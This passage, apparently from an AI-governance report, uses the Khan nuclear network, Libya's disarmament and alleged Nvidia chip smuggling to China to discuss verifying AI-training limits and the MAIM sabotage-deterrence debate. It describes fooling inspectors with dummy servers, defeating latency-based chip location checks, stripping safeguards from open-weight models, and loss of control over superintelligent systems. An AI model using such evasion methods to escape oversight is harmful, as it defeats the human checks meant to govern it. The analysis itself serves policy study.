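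On 1 December Qatar said it was still passing messages between the two sides. Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens* reports that Trump had told reporters a few days earlier that if the United States attacked again, it would hit Pickaxe Mountain, another nuclear site. Iran had already made its own threat on 31 October, when its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said it was considering whether to keep its long-standing ban on nuclear weapons if the fighting resumed, but had not yet decided, according to the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS (2026).

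## Suppliers outside the deal, from the Khan network to AI chip smugglers

Iran built its enrichment programme partly on centrifuges and drawings that A. Q. Khan sold it. Khan was not a party to any agreement on the programme, and no concession to Tehran could have stopped him from selling to someone else. An agreement to limit AI chips would have the same weakness, because a smuggler who is not a party to it can help a government cheat. The best-known theory of how outsiders wreck agreements, and what to do about them, comes from the study of civil wars.

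### What a spoiler wants

In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a peace threatens their power, outlook or interests and who use violence to undermine it. By his definition, spoilers exist only after at least two warring sides have publicly committed to a settlement. Some have signed the settlement and quietly fail to carry it out, while others attack it from outside.

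Stedman sorts spoilers by their aims. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may make heavy sacrifices to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power and will not change its mind. A greedy spoiler asks for more when the likely losses and risks are low and settles for less when they rise.

The outsiders who oversee a peace, usually the United Nations in the cases Stedman studied, can respond to a spoiler with inducement, socialisation or coercion. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it demands, which suits a limited spoiler if the other parties can accept those demands. Socialisation means setting standards of behaviour and using rewards, punishments and persuasion to get the spoiler to meet them. Stedman recommends it for greedy spoilers, because concessions alone encourage them to ask for more and punishment alone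 does not address their real fears. Total spoilers require coercion, so the peacemakers must either defeat them or carry on without them, which Stedman calls the "departing-train" strategy.

In Mozambique the UN met costly demands from the rebel movement RENAMO, which then disarmed and accepted that it had lost an election. Inducements failed in Angola, where Jonas Savimbi rejected an election result in 1992 and returned to war. Mediators kept offering him a role in negotiations, and about 300,000 people died. In Rwanda the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out the peace accords. The threat pressured him but also emboldened Hutu extremists outside the accords, who wanted the peacekeepers gone and soon committed genocide.

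Stedman studied only five cases, and classifying a leader as a greedy or total spoiler takes judgement. He says he relied on evidence of each spoiler's intentions at the time, but he already knew how the cases had turned out when he classified them. A diplomat in the middle of a crisis would find it harder to tell which type of spoiler a leader is.

A dealer in centrifuges or chips is not a spoiler in Stedman's sense, since he uses no violence and may be in business before any deal exists. He may not want the deal to fail, because a ban raises the price of smuggled goods and he profits most when the ban stays in force but can be evaded. Negotiators also cannot win him over with a share of power.

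Stedman's advice to match the response to a spoiler's aim still applies, especially his description of greedy spoilers. So does his finding that a government that sponsors a spoiler is both the biggest liability in a peace process and a possible source of leverage over the spoiler. Khan had such a sponsor in Pakistan.

### Centrifuges for sale

In the 1970s Khan set up a network to buy parts abroad for Pakistan's centrifuges, and he later used the same contacts to sell. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, date his first major sale to 1987, when Iran received help with centrifuges. In late 1990, soon after the UN imposed an embargo on Iraq, Khan offered Baghdad centrifuges and help with designing a bomb. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors that they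 had received nothing. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), an article published by RUSI, a London defence institute.

Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges of the faster of Pakistan's two early models. That was enough to make highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to find about a million parts. The network also supplied Libya with a bomb design, which appears to have come to Pakistan from China in the early 1980s.

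Khan's associates divided the work among about six main workshops. A Malaysian factory made aluminium parts, apparently without its owners knowing what they were for. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies from components bought in Europe and elsewhere. A South African company built equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges, but tried and failed to make the steel rotors. The workshops sent their goods with false end-user certificates to Dubai, where the network repackaged them for Libya. An export official in any of these countries could see only a small share of the order, and many of the parts had innocent uses.

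Experts disagree about how much Khan's goods helped his customers. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran would probably not have been able to enrich uranium with centrifuges without him, and that Libya could have assembled its plant in four or five years. Salisbury is more doubtful. Much of what Khan sold was second-hand, and some was so poor that he had to replace it. Libya lacked people who could use the equipment, and most of it barely left its packing crates. Iran and North Korea did much better, but they had engineers and buying networks of their own. Khan probably saved capable customers several years, but the parts he delivered were not enough to make a country a nuclear power if it lacked the skills to use them.

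Khan fits Stedman's description of a greedy spoiler quite well. He took few risks for two decades, and his offers grew from drawings and used machines to a complete plant with a weapon design. Money was one of his motives, but Albright and Hinderstein also mention Islamic solidarity and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. So paying him to stop would not have been a safe solution.

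American intelligence had penetrated the network at least partly by 2000, but Pakistan did not arrest Khan until February 2004. Most Pakistanis regarded him as a national hero. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, recalled telling President Pervez Musharraf that Washington would disclose what it knew within weeks and that he needed to deal with Khan first. Khan confessed, said he had acted alone, and received a conditional pardon and house arrest. Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but did not let any outsider interview him. Many experts doubted that he had acted alone, a claim that obviously suited Pakistan.

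Elsewhere, prosecutors had trouble convicting Khan's suppliers, partly because the evidence was spread across many countries. American RadioWorks reported that Swiss authorities dropped part of their case against Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, engineers accused of organising the shipments from Malaysia to Libya.

### How Libya gave up its programme

The network collapsed because Libya, its best customer, changed sides. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons and admit inspectors. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* begins two decades earlier, with President Reagan's sanctions and then his air strikes in 1986. Muammar Gaddafi used the strikes to rally support at home. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain held Libya responsible.

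The UN imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, which made it much harder for the country to get around the American ones. By 1997 African and Arab governments were pressing for the UN sanctions to end. The United States and Britain expected to lose them anyway, so in August 1998 they offered to suspend them if Libya sent two suspects for trial before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Gaddafi worried that the trial might be used to overthrow him, but he agreed after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan passed on a promise that it would not be used to undermine his government. The suspects arrived in April 1999.

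Secret talks between American, British and Libyan officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya had offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it and partly because intelligence reports showed only a rudimentary nuclear programme. The talks stopped in 2000, for fear of a leak during the American election campaign, and resumed in October 2001. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Libya told the British that it was ready to negotiate seriously about the weapons. In August it agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families.

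On 4 October 2003 a German-owned ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts, the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. Soon afterwards Libya let American and British experts visit its laboratories and weapons sites, where they found more nuclear work than they had expected.

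### Force, sanctions or assurance

Explanations of why Libya disarmed differ, and each of these came from someone with reason to prefer it. President Bush said Libya understood that America would enforce its demands. Vice-President Cheney pointed out that the announcement came days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said the capture had nothing to do with Libya's decision. Indyk argued that Libya would have disarmed without a war in Iraq, and Libya's prime minister said his government had simply studied its own interests.

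Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force was a factor in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs, but probably not the most important one. They argue that coercion works when the demand is limited, each concession earns a known reward, and refusal carries a believable penalty. American policy met all three conditions only after 1999. They also stress changes inside Libya, where officials who wanted foreign investment had won an argument with hardliners by 1998.

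Indyk's account of the 1999 offer is the main evidence against the view that Libya disarmed mostly because of the Iraq war. But Libya gave up little by offering to end programmes that Washington considered rudimentary, and it went on receiving centrifuge parts until October 2003, seven months after it had said it was ready to make a deal. It may not have decided whether to disarm, or it may have hoped to surrender its chemical weapons and keep the enrichment plant. The war could have made accepting the parts look more dangerous, but it could also have reassured Gaddafi, since the American army was busy in Iraq and the invasion had made another one politically harder.

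The evidence that sanctions influenced Libya is stronger, though it does not explain why Libya acted in 2003. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, so the country needed American parts. The head of its national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for discarded equipment to recondition. Oil prices then rose, and Libya's annual oil revenue went from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion between 2000 and 2003. The economic pressure was therefore easing when Libya acted, but American sanctions were still in place, and the pressure had lasted long enough to persuade important people in Tripoli that they needed the United States.

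The seizure at Taranto best explains the timing and scope of the final agreement. Until then, Libya could discuss its weapons in general terms. Once the Americans and British had the parts, they could show how much they knew, as Pauly advises, without exposing their informants inside Khan's network.

Jentleson and Whytock found that the Libyans asked at every stage for assurances that the United States wanted to change Libya's policies and not its government. Some American officials did want to remove Gaddafi. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly argued for adding democracy and human rights to the agenda, and the British persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton, then a State Department official, off the negotiating team. Jentleson and Whytock call the assurances "absolutely crucial". Libya's repeated requests show at least that it took the risk of regime change seriously, though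 nobody can say whether it would have refused the deal without the assurances.

### What happened to Gaddafi

The United States lifted most of its sanctions within a year, and the bargain lasted for more than seven years. In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and the next month his forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. An American-led coalition started bombing two days later, and NATO kept up the campaign for about seven months. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

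Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea felt Gaddafi's fate had vindicated its decision to build nuclear weapons. In April 2013, Iranian hardliners cited Libya to argue against any nuclear concessions in that month's talks. The bombing also damaged the coalition that had made sanctions on Libya effective. Russia and China had let the resolution through to protect civilians, and they believed they had been deceived when the campaign helped overthrow the government.

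Western governments could reply that they attacked because of Benghazi, not because they had been waiting for Libya to disarm. That may be true, but it would not reassure another ruler thinking of disarming. The United States could reconsider its promise at any time, but Gaddafi could not rebuild his programme when circumstances changed. This is Fearon's commitment problem, which good faith in 2003 did not solve.

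The effect on later bargaining is easy to exaggerate, though. North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so what happened in Libya can only have confirmed a choice it had already made. Iran signed its interim nuclear deal in November 2013, seven months after the hardliners had held up Libya as a warning. Unlike Gaddafi, it kept some of its centrifuges. A target that remembers Libya may therefore still make a deal, but insist on keeping part of what it is bargaining over. In an AI agreement, a government with that fear would rather accept a cap on new training than hand over chips.

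### Stopping shipments and changing laws

While Libya was negotiating, the United States was trying to make such shipments easier to stop. In December 2002 a Spanish warship had boarded a vessel from North Korea and found 15 hidden Scud-type missiles. Spain and the United States had no legal grounds to seize the missiles and had to let them continue to Yemen. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes this failure as part of the reason for the initiative, which President Bush announced in May 2003.

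Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) promise to use their existing laws to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. They hold exercises and name officials whom other members can call. The initiative has no secretariat and creates no new legal powers. Membership grew from 11 countries to 105 by 2018. The United States also signed agreements with 11 countries where foreign shipowners often register their vessels, including Panama and Liberia. These agreements typically give the country where a ship is registered two hours to object before Americans board it.

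American officials repeatedly credited the PSI with the seizure of the BBC China's cargo. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese 2005) quotes John Wolf, who had led non-proliferation work at the State Department, as saying that the operation was separate from the PSI and grew out of earlier efforts to track Khan. Officials later claimed that the PSI had helped to stop more than 30 shipments, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these might have been stopped without it. The seizure at Taranto depended mainly on knowing which five containers to unload, and a promise to cooperate does not provide that information.

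The PSI also covers only commercial transport, so a government can move forbidden goods in its own ships and aircraft. Pakistan reportedly did this in 2002, when a military plane collected missile parts in North Korea. Pakistan and China had still not joined the initiative in 2018.

The other response was a change in the law. On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's arrest, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540*, which requires every country to outlaw the manufacture, possession and trafficking of these weapons by "non-State actors". Countries must also secure related materials, control exports and goods in transit, check end users, and punish violations. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that the resolution binds all UN members but does not authorise force, so its effect depends on whether governments carry it out. An American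 draft had called on states to interdict shipments, but China objected to the word, and the final text asks only for "cooperative action".

A committee of the Security Council monitors compliance. Its mandate runs until November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Resolution 1540 works best against smugglers whose own governments want to catch them. It defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan fit that definition by Pakistan's account, and a Pakistani law against his exports would have covered him. But if his government had quietly approved the sales, the same law would have achieved little, because the officials responsible for enforcing it would have been his partners.

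Governments could use it as a model for AI. Signatories to an agreement on chips could ask the Security Council to require every country to license large sales, check end users and prosecute brokers. This would reach suppliers in countries that never signed. But while officials who find a centrifuge rotor in a container have good reason to be suspicious, a crate of AI servers is an ordinary commercial shipment, so they would have to know where it was really going.

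### Smuggled chips

American prosecutors have repeatedly described the same route. A front company buys Nvidia hardware legally, the paperwork lists a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in South-East Asia sends it on to China. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) counts 11 people charged between November 2025 and October 2026, two of whom had pleaded guilty by the end of November.

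The earliest of the four cases involved Janford Realtor, a Florida company. Prosecutors say it sent China at least 50 H200 chips, several batches of H100s and ten supercomputers (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025). Weeks later, on the same day that President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, against another American smuggling operation (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026).

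The largest case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a senior vice-president, a sales manager and a contractor. They allege that a company in South-East Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The vice-president, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

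In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer business, with sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* notes that neither country needed a licence to buy the chips. One of Lui's purchase orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million.

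A server of this type normally holds eight chips, so each chip in this order cost about $35,000. The table uses that price to estimate how many chips the other cases involve. It also shows how long the chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP if they were all in one cluster and each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the speed assumed earlier.

| Alleged shipments | Value | Chips at $35,000 each | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
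|---|---|---|---|
| Lui, sent to China | $300 million | about 8,500 | 340 days |
| Super Micro, sent to China | $510 million | about 14,500 | 200 days |
| The four cases together | $974 million | about 28,000 | 105 days |
| Super Micro, everything ordered | $2.5 billion | about 71,000 | 41 days |

These figures are rough. Some of the servers held newer chips, which are more expensive and more powerful, and smugglers probably sold to many buyers rather than supplying one data centre. Most of the charges are unproven. Even so, the alleged shipments are large enough to matter for a limit on training.

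Court cases cover only the smuggling that was detected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The four prosecutions span several years and together involve about a fifth of that number of chips. The range is wide because researchers have to piece the trade together from press reports, court papers and sellers' claims. An inspector who had to confirm China's declared stock of chips would face the same uncertainty, and could not use American sales records to resolve it.

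Nvidia argues that smuggling is not worthwhile because it will not service or repair diverted equipment, and a data centre is hard to run without support. The lack of support must reduce the chips' value, but buyers who allegedly took half a billion dollars' worth through one channel evidently expected to manage without it. Maruccia also mentions reports that smuggled chips helped the Chinese company DeepSeek develop its models.

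### Finding out where a chip is

The Super Micro case also shows how someone can deceive an inspector who counts boxes. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the accused men showed inspectors dummy servers with the company's packaging and labels after the real ones had already gone to China. Inspections can also be a lot of work, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions one that involved 2,107 servers. A dummy can't do calculations, so auditors of an AI agreement would need to switch the machines on and run a calculation on them.

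Another method is to make the chip report its location. A server at a known address sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

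The check has two weaknesses. A smuggler who extracts the chip's secret key could respond from a different machine in the right place, and a chip in a data centre cut off from the internet would not respond at all. In the second case, the authorities would at least know which chips to look for. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the method is attractive because it discloses very little, since the response does not reveal what the chip is computing. A government might still refuse to let a foreign server contact chips on its military bases.

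Senator Tom Cotton proposed in May 2025 requiring exporters to build some form of location checking into advanced chips. The measure the Commerce Department was preparing at the end of November 2026 relies on licences instead. EconoTimes reports that shipments of advanced chips to five countries will need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Officials can examine the buyer before the sale, which should make it harder to use a front company in a country where shipments previously needed no permission. But they cannot tell from a licence whether an approved buyer has resold the chips.

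### Models that nobody can recall

A smuggled chip will eventually wear out, and an inspector may find it before then, but neither the developer nor a government can get back every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it or alter it, including by retraining it to remove its safeguards. A treaty could forbid future releases, but models already released would remain available.

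How much this matters depends on how far open models are behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in 2026. If that holds, governments will have about four months after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it is available to almost anyone. They could use that time to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the new model can break into. The figure is an average for general capability, so the gap for a particular danger could be longer or shorter.

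If the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models but let developers below the limit continue, open models could match the best closed ones within months. Any rule about who may use the closed models would then lose much of its purpose. Catching up might take longer than before, because some open developers train on the answers of closed models and would have no stronger ones to copy. But the limit would have to cover publishing models as well as training them, or take effect before closed models reached the abilities that governments most feared.

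Governments that restrict the publication of weights would also give up some benefits. Researchers can study an open model directly, and small companies and poorer countries can use it without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. Developers who publish their models therefore have legitimate reasons to oppose such a rule. In Stedman's terms, many of them are probably limited spoilers at most, and a rule that exempted weaker models might satisfy them. Someone who objects to any government control of AI would not accept that compromise, and would need only one opportunity to publish a stolen model.

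### Who could break a limit on training

Only a few private organisations could break a limit on frontier training by themselves. Doing so would take tens of thousands of chips in one place, the electricity to run them, and people who know how to train a large model. The leading AI companies have all of this, and the biggest cloud companies have the chips and could rent them to someone with the skills. A government that wants to control these firms can, because they have bank accounts and they have buildings that inspectors can visit. If their government instead wants them to continue, they become part of its covert project.

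Smugglers lack the skills and data centres to train advanced AI, but they can supply a government that has both. The shipments in the Super Micro case could have completed a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under seven months, while the 50 H200s that prosecutors traced to Janford would have needed about 150 years. An agreement can therefore tolerate a lot of small-scale smuggling, provided the chips do not all reach the same buyer. Inspectors should worry most about large server makers and distributors, where one corrupt employee can divert more chips than many small front companies can.

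A criminal group with a few dozen chips can download an open model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack computer networks, and a limit on training will not prevent this. But the group cannot produce a system far more capable than the published ones, so it cannot give a rival state the same reason to abandon the agreement as a secret frontier training run would.

Better training methods would gradually move this boundary. If the number of chips needed halves each year, as assumed earlier, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 2,500 in two years. Those chips would cost about $90 million at the price Lui paid, and smuggling operations smaller than those already brought to court could by then supply them.

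## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government hiding a training run may worry less about inspectors than about a rival willing to wreck its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the major powers would sabotage any AI project that threatened to let one state dominate the rest, and argued that the threat of sabotage could deter them all from attempting one. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

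### Why a rival would attack

The argument starts from superintelligence in its usual, narrower sense, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state could design weapons its rivals could not match, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. They would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they thought the state could control the system. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because no promise a state makes today would bind it once it was that powerful.

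The main danger in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival six months behind could then lack the equivalent of five years' progress at the old pace.

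Hendrycks and colleagues also think these projects are easy to sabotage. Satellites can spot a large data centre above ground, and a modern missile can destroy it. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying on the developers. The next step is covert sabotage of a training run, so that the finished system performs poorly. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on the same targets, and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. The paper expects physical strikes to be unnecessary. The earlier steps give the target several chances to back down.

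"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the standoff is unlikely to stay stable on its own. It recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a war. It also recommends that they build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defences kept each superpower vulnerable to the other. Governments should also keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, which threats may not deter. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complies.

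*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that threatening sabotage is better than a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. It says the standoff should not last for decades and should ideally lead to better relations, then to a slow recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared.

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the rival knows which projects would provoke an attack and the side making the threat notices such a project in time. The attack must also delay the project long enough to matter, and the rival must be safer if it stops than if it continues.

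### Whether the target knows the line

The recursion is the clearest line proposed for MAIM. Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, replied that there will be no particular day on which a developer crosses such a line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that AI already speeds up AI research and will do so a little more with each new model. This can happen even if a developer is not aiming at automated research, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Even a developer with no wish to test anyone would find it hard to avoid the small violations Schelling described.

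Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the threat of sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. They add that governments see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would require them to change their minds about both.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (AI that matches people at most tasks) would be useless. But they expect governments to clarify the line through talks, and if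 those fail, the first small attacks would show where it is.

The power grid is a weak comparison because nobody shuts down a foreign grid by accident, and a government can easily avoid coming close to doing so. AI companies, however, have commercial reasons to automate as much of their research as they can, so they will keep getting closer to the point that would provoke sabotage without knowing where it is. The published 2026 agreements between the United States and China do not identify any AI project that either government would treat as a threat.

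### Whether the rival sees it in time

Even a clear line would be of little use if the rival could not tell when someone had crossed it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that counting chips and data centres would be enough, because progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less hardware than leading American models, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. Research is also spread across many laboratories, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to mislead foreign spies about its progress.

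Arnold worries that the United States could misjudge China's AI work in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack, or it might miss a new method and not act until too late. Each government would also know that the other could misjudge it, which gives both a reason to strike first. Spying may calm these fears, but spies who check a rival's progress can also steal its discoveries.

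The biggest disagreement is over how much time governments would have to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that takes minutes, hours or days, which is too fast for any government to investigate and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it turned out to be shorter, they say, governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier line. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

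Proponents of MAIM are right that abandoning it would not remove the danger of a mistaken attack. But they also claim that the threat of sabotage will deter rivals, and a developer who expects to finish undetected has little reason to fear sabotage.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could see this far more easily, and a government would have more time to act. But countries would have to give up or postpone many of the benefits of advanced AI. A ban on recursion alone would require them to give up much less, but is much harder to check.

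### How much delay an attack buys

MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, also draws on tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on more slowly. He had not seen a game in which even physical strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and the players could only guess how well real attacks would work.

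The time a rival needs to react matters as much as the damage it does. Suppose, for illustration, that a country starts a recursion that would give it a decisive lead after 12 months. Its rival takes four months to detect this with confidence and two more to decide on an attack and prepare it, so it attacks after six months. If the attack sets the project back nine months, the country is then 15 months from a decisive lead, further than when it began. Another attack six months later would set it back again.

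Now suppose the country has spare chips and good backups, so each attack sets it back only two months. It has done six months of work by the first attack and keeps four. By the second attack, in month 12, it has ten months of work and keeps eight. It finishes in month 16, two months before a third attack could come.

| Work needed | Time to notice and attack | Loss from each attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
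| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | Never finishes |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 months | Finishes in month 16 |
| 12 months | 2 months | 2 months | Never finishes |
| 5 months | 6 months | 9 months | Finishes in month 5, before any attack |

In the third row, resident inspectors report the recursion immediately, so the rival's only delay is the two months it takes to decide and prepare. Small attacks are enough, because each one wipes out everything the project has gained since the previous one. Good inspections could therefore let a state rely on less destructive threats. In the last row, the project finishes before the first attack, so the amount of damage the rival could do doesn't matter.

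The example favours MAIM in one way, by assuming that the rival can keep attacking for as long as necessary. In practice the target would improve its defences and might retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. They also doubt that sabotage could hold AI back permanently, because better chips and algorithms might eventually let a developer do without a large data centre.

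Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival's project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on protection, which slows its research. It may also choose less alarming methods. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

A delay might also be enough for a follower. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. An attack that delayed American developers by nine months would then have let China catch up, provided that its own work continued. A defender of MAIM made a similar point in the comments under their essay, counting the theft of a rival's model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But once China had caught up, the United States would have the same reason to attack Chinese projects.

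### Whether stopping is safer than carrying on

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raised what may be the most damaging objection. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If so, the state might as well continue, because an attack would take only what it would have given up anyway, and without one it may win everything.

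Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades the target that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the target suffer even if the plan succeeds. Threatening sabotage is mostly deterrence by denial. MIRI thinks the delay it causes is too weak a threat against a state that hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. To deter that state, the rival would probably also have to threaten punishment by attacking things unrelated to AI, which is far more likely to start a war.

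The best answer is to forbid less. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky work, such as a recursion. A country that gave up only that work could keep the rest of its AI industry, while a country that defied the threat might lose its largest data centres. A country would then clearly lose less by stopping than by carrying on. But this works only if the ban is narrow, and narrow bans are the hardest for outsiders to monitor.

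The target also has to believe that the rival would attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that other threats could deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because MAIM relies on pre-emption. A state attacks the project before it is finished, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme, and it does not matter whether the victim can tell who was responsible.

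Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so we can learn little from its case about what China would risk against the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer precedent. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. One case proves little, but it shows that a state may tolerate a project it fears rather than start a war.

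Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it also cannot show the target what the attacker will not tolerate unless the target notices it. The paper recommends it partly because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes an attack hard to recognise. A developer who blames a software fault will repair it and continue.

Even a target that believes the threat needs some assurance that stopping its project will keep it safe. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest transparency, because a rival that can see a project is harmless has no reason to attack it. Yet they also want states to leave their data centres unfortified, and inspectors would learn where everything is, which could help a rival attack. Coe and Vaynman found the same danger in weapons inspections. A state that remembers the attacks on Iran during negotiations will want more assurance than inspections alone can give. Hendrycks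 and colleagues have much more to say about making the threat believable than about how it would end once the target complies.

### How the leader could reassure its rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its rivals not to attack first if it were about to gain overwhelming power from AI. Hendrycks and Khoja had written that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what the leading state could do to earn some trust.

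Complete trust may not be necessary. In their model, the rival weighs the harm of war against the harm of being dominated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would do it 20 units of harm and domination 100. It should then attack if it thinks domination is more than 20 per cent likely. Domination requires that AI can give someone such power, that the United States gets it, and that the United States then uses it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival thinks each step is 60 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of domination is 21.6 per cent and it attacks. If the United States can lower the last figure to 50 per cent, the probability falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits. But if the rival were already certain of the first two steps, the United States would have to get the last one below 20 per cent, which is much harder.

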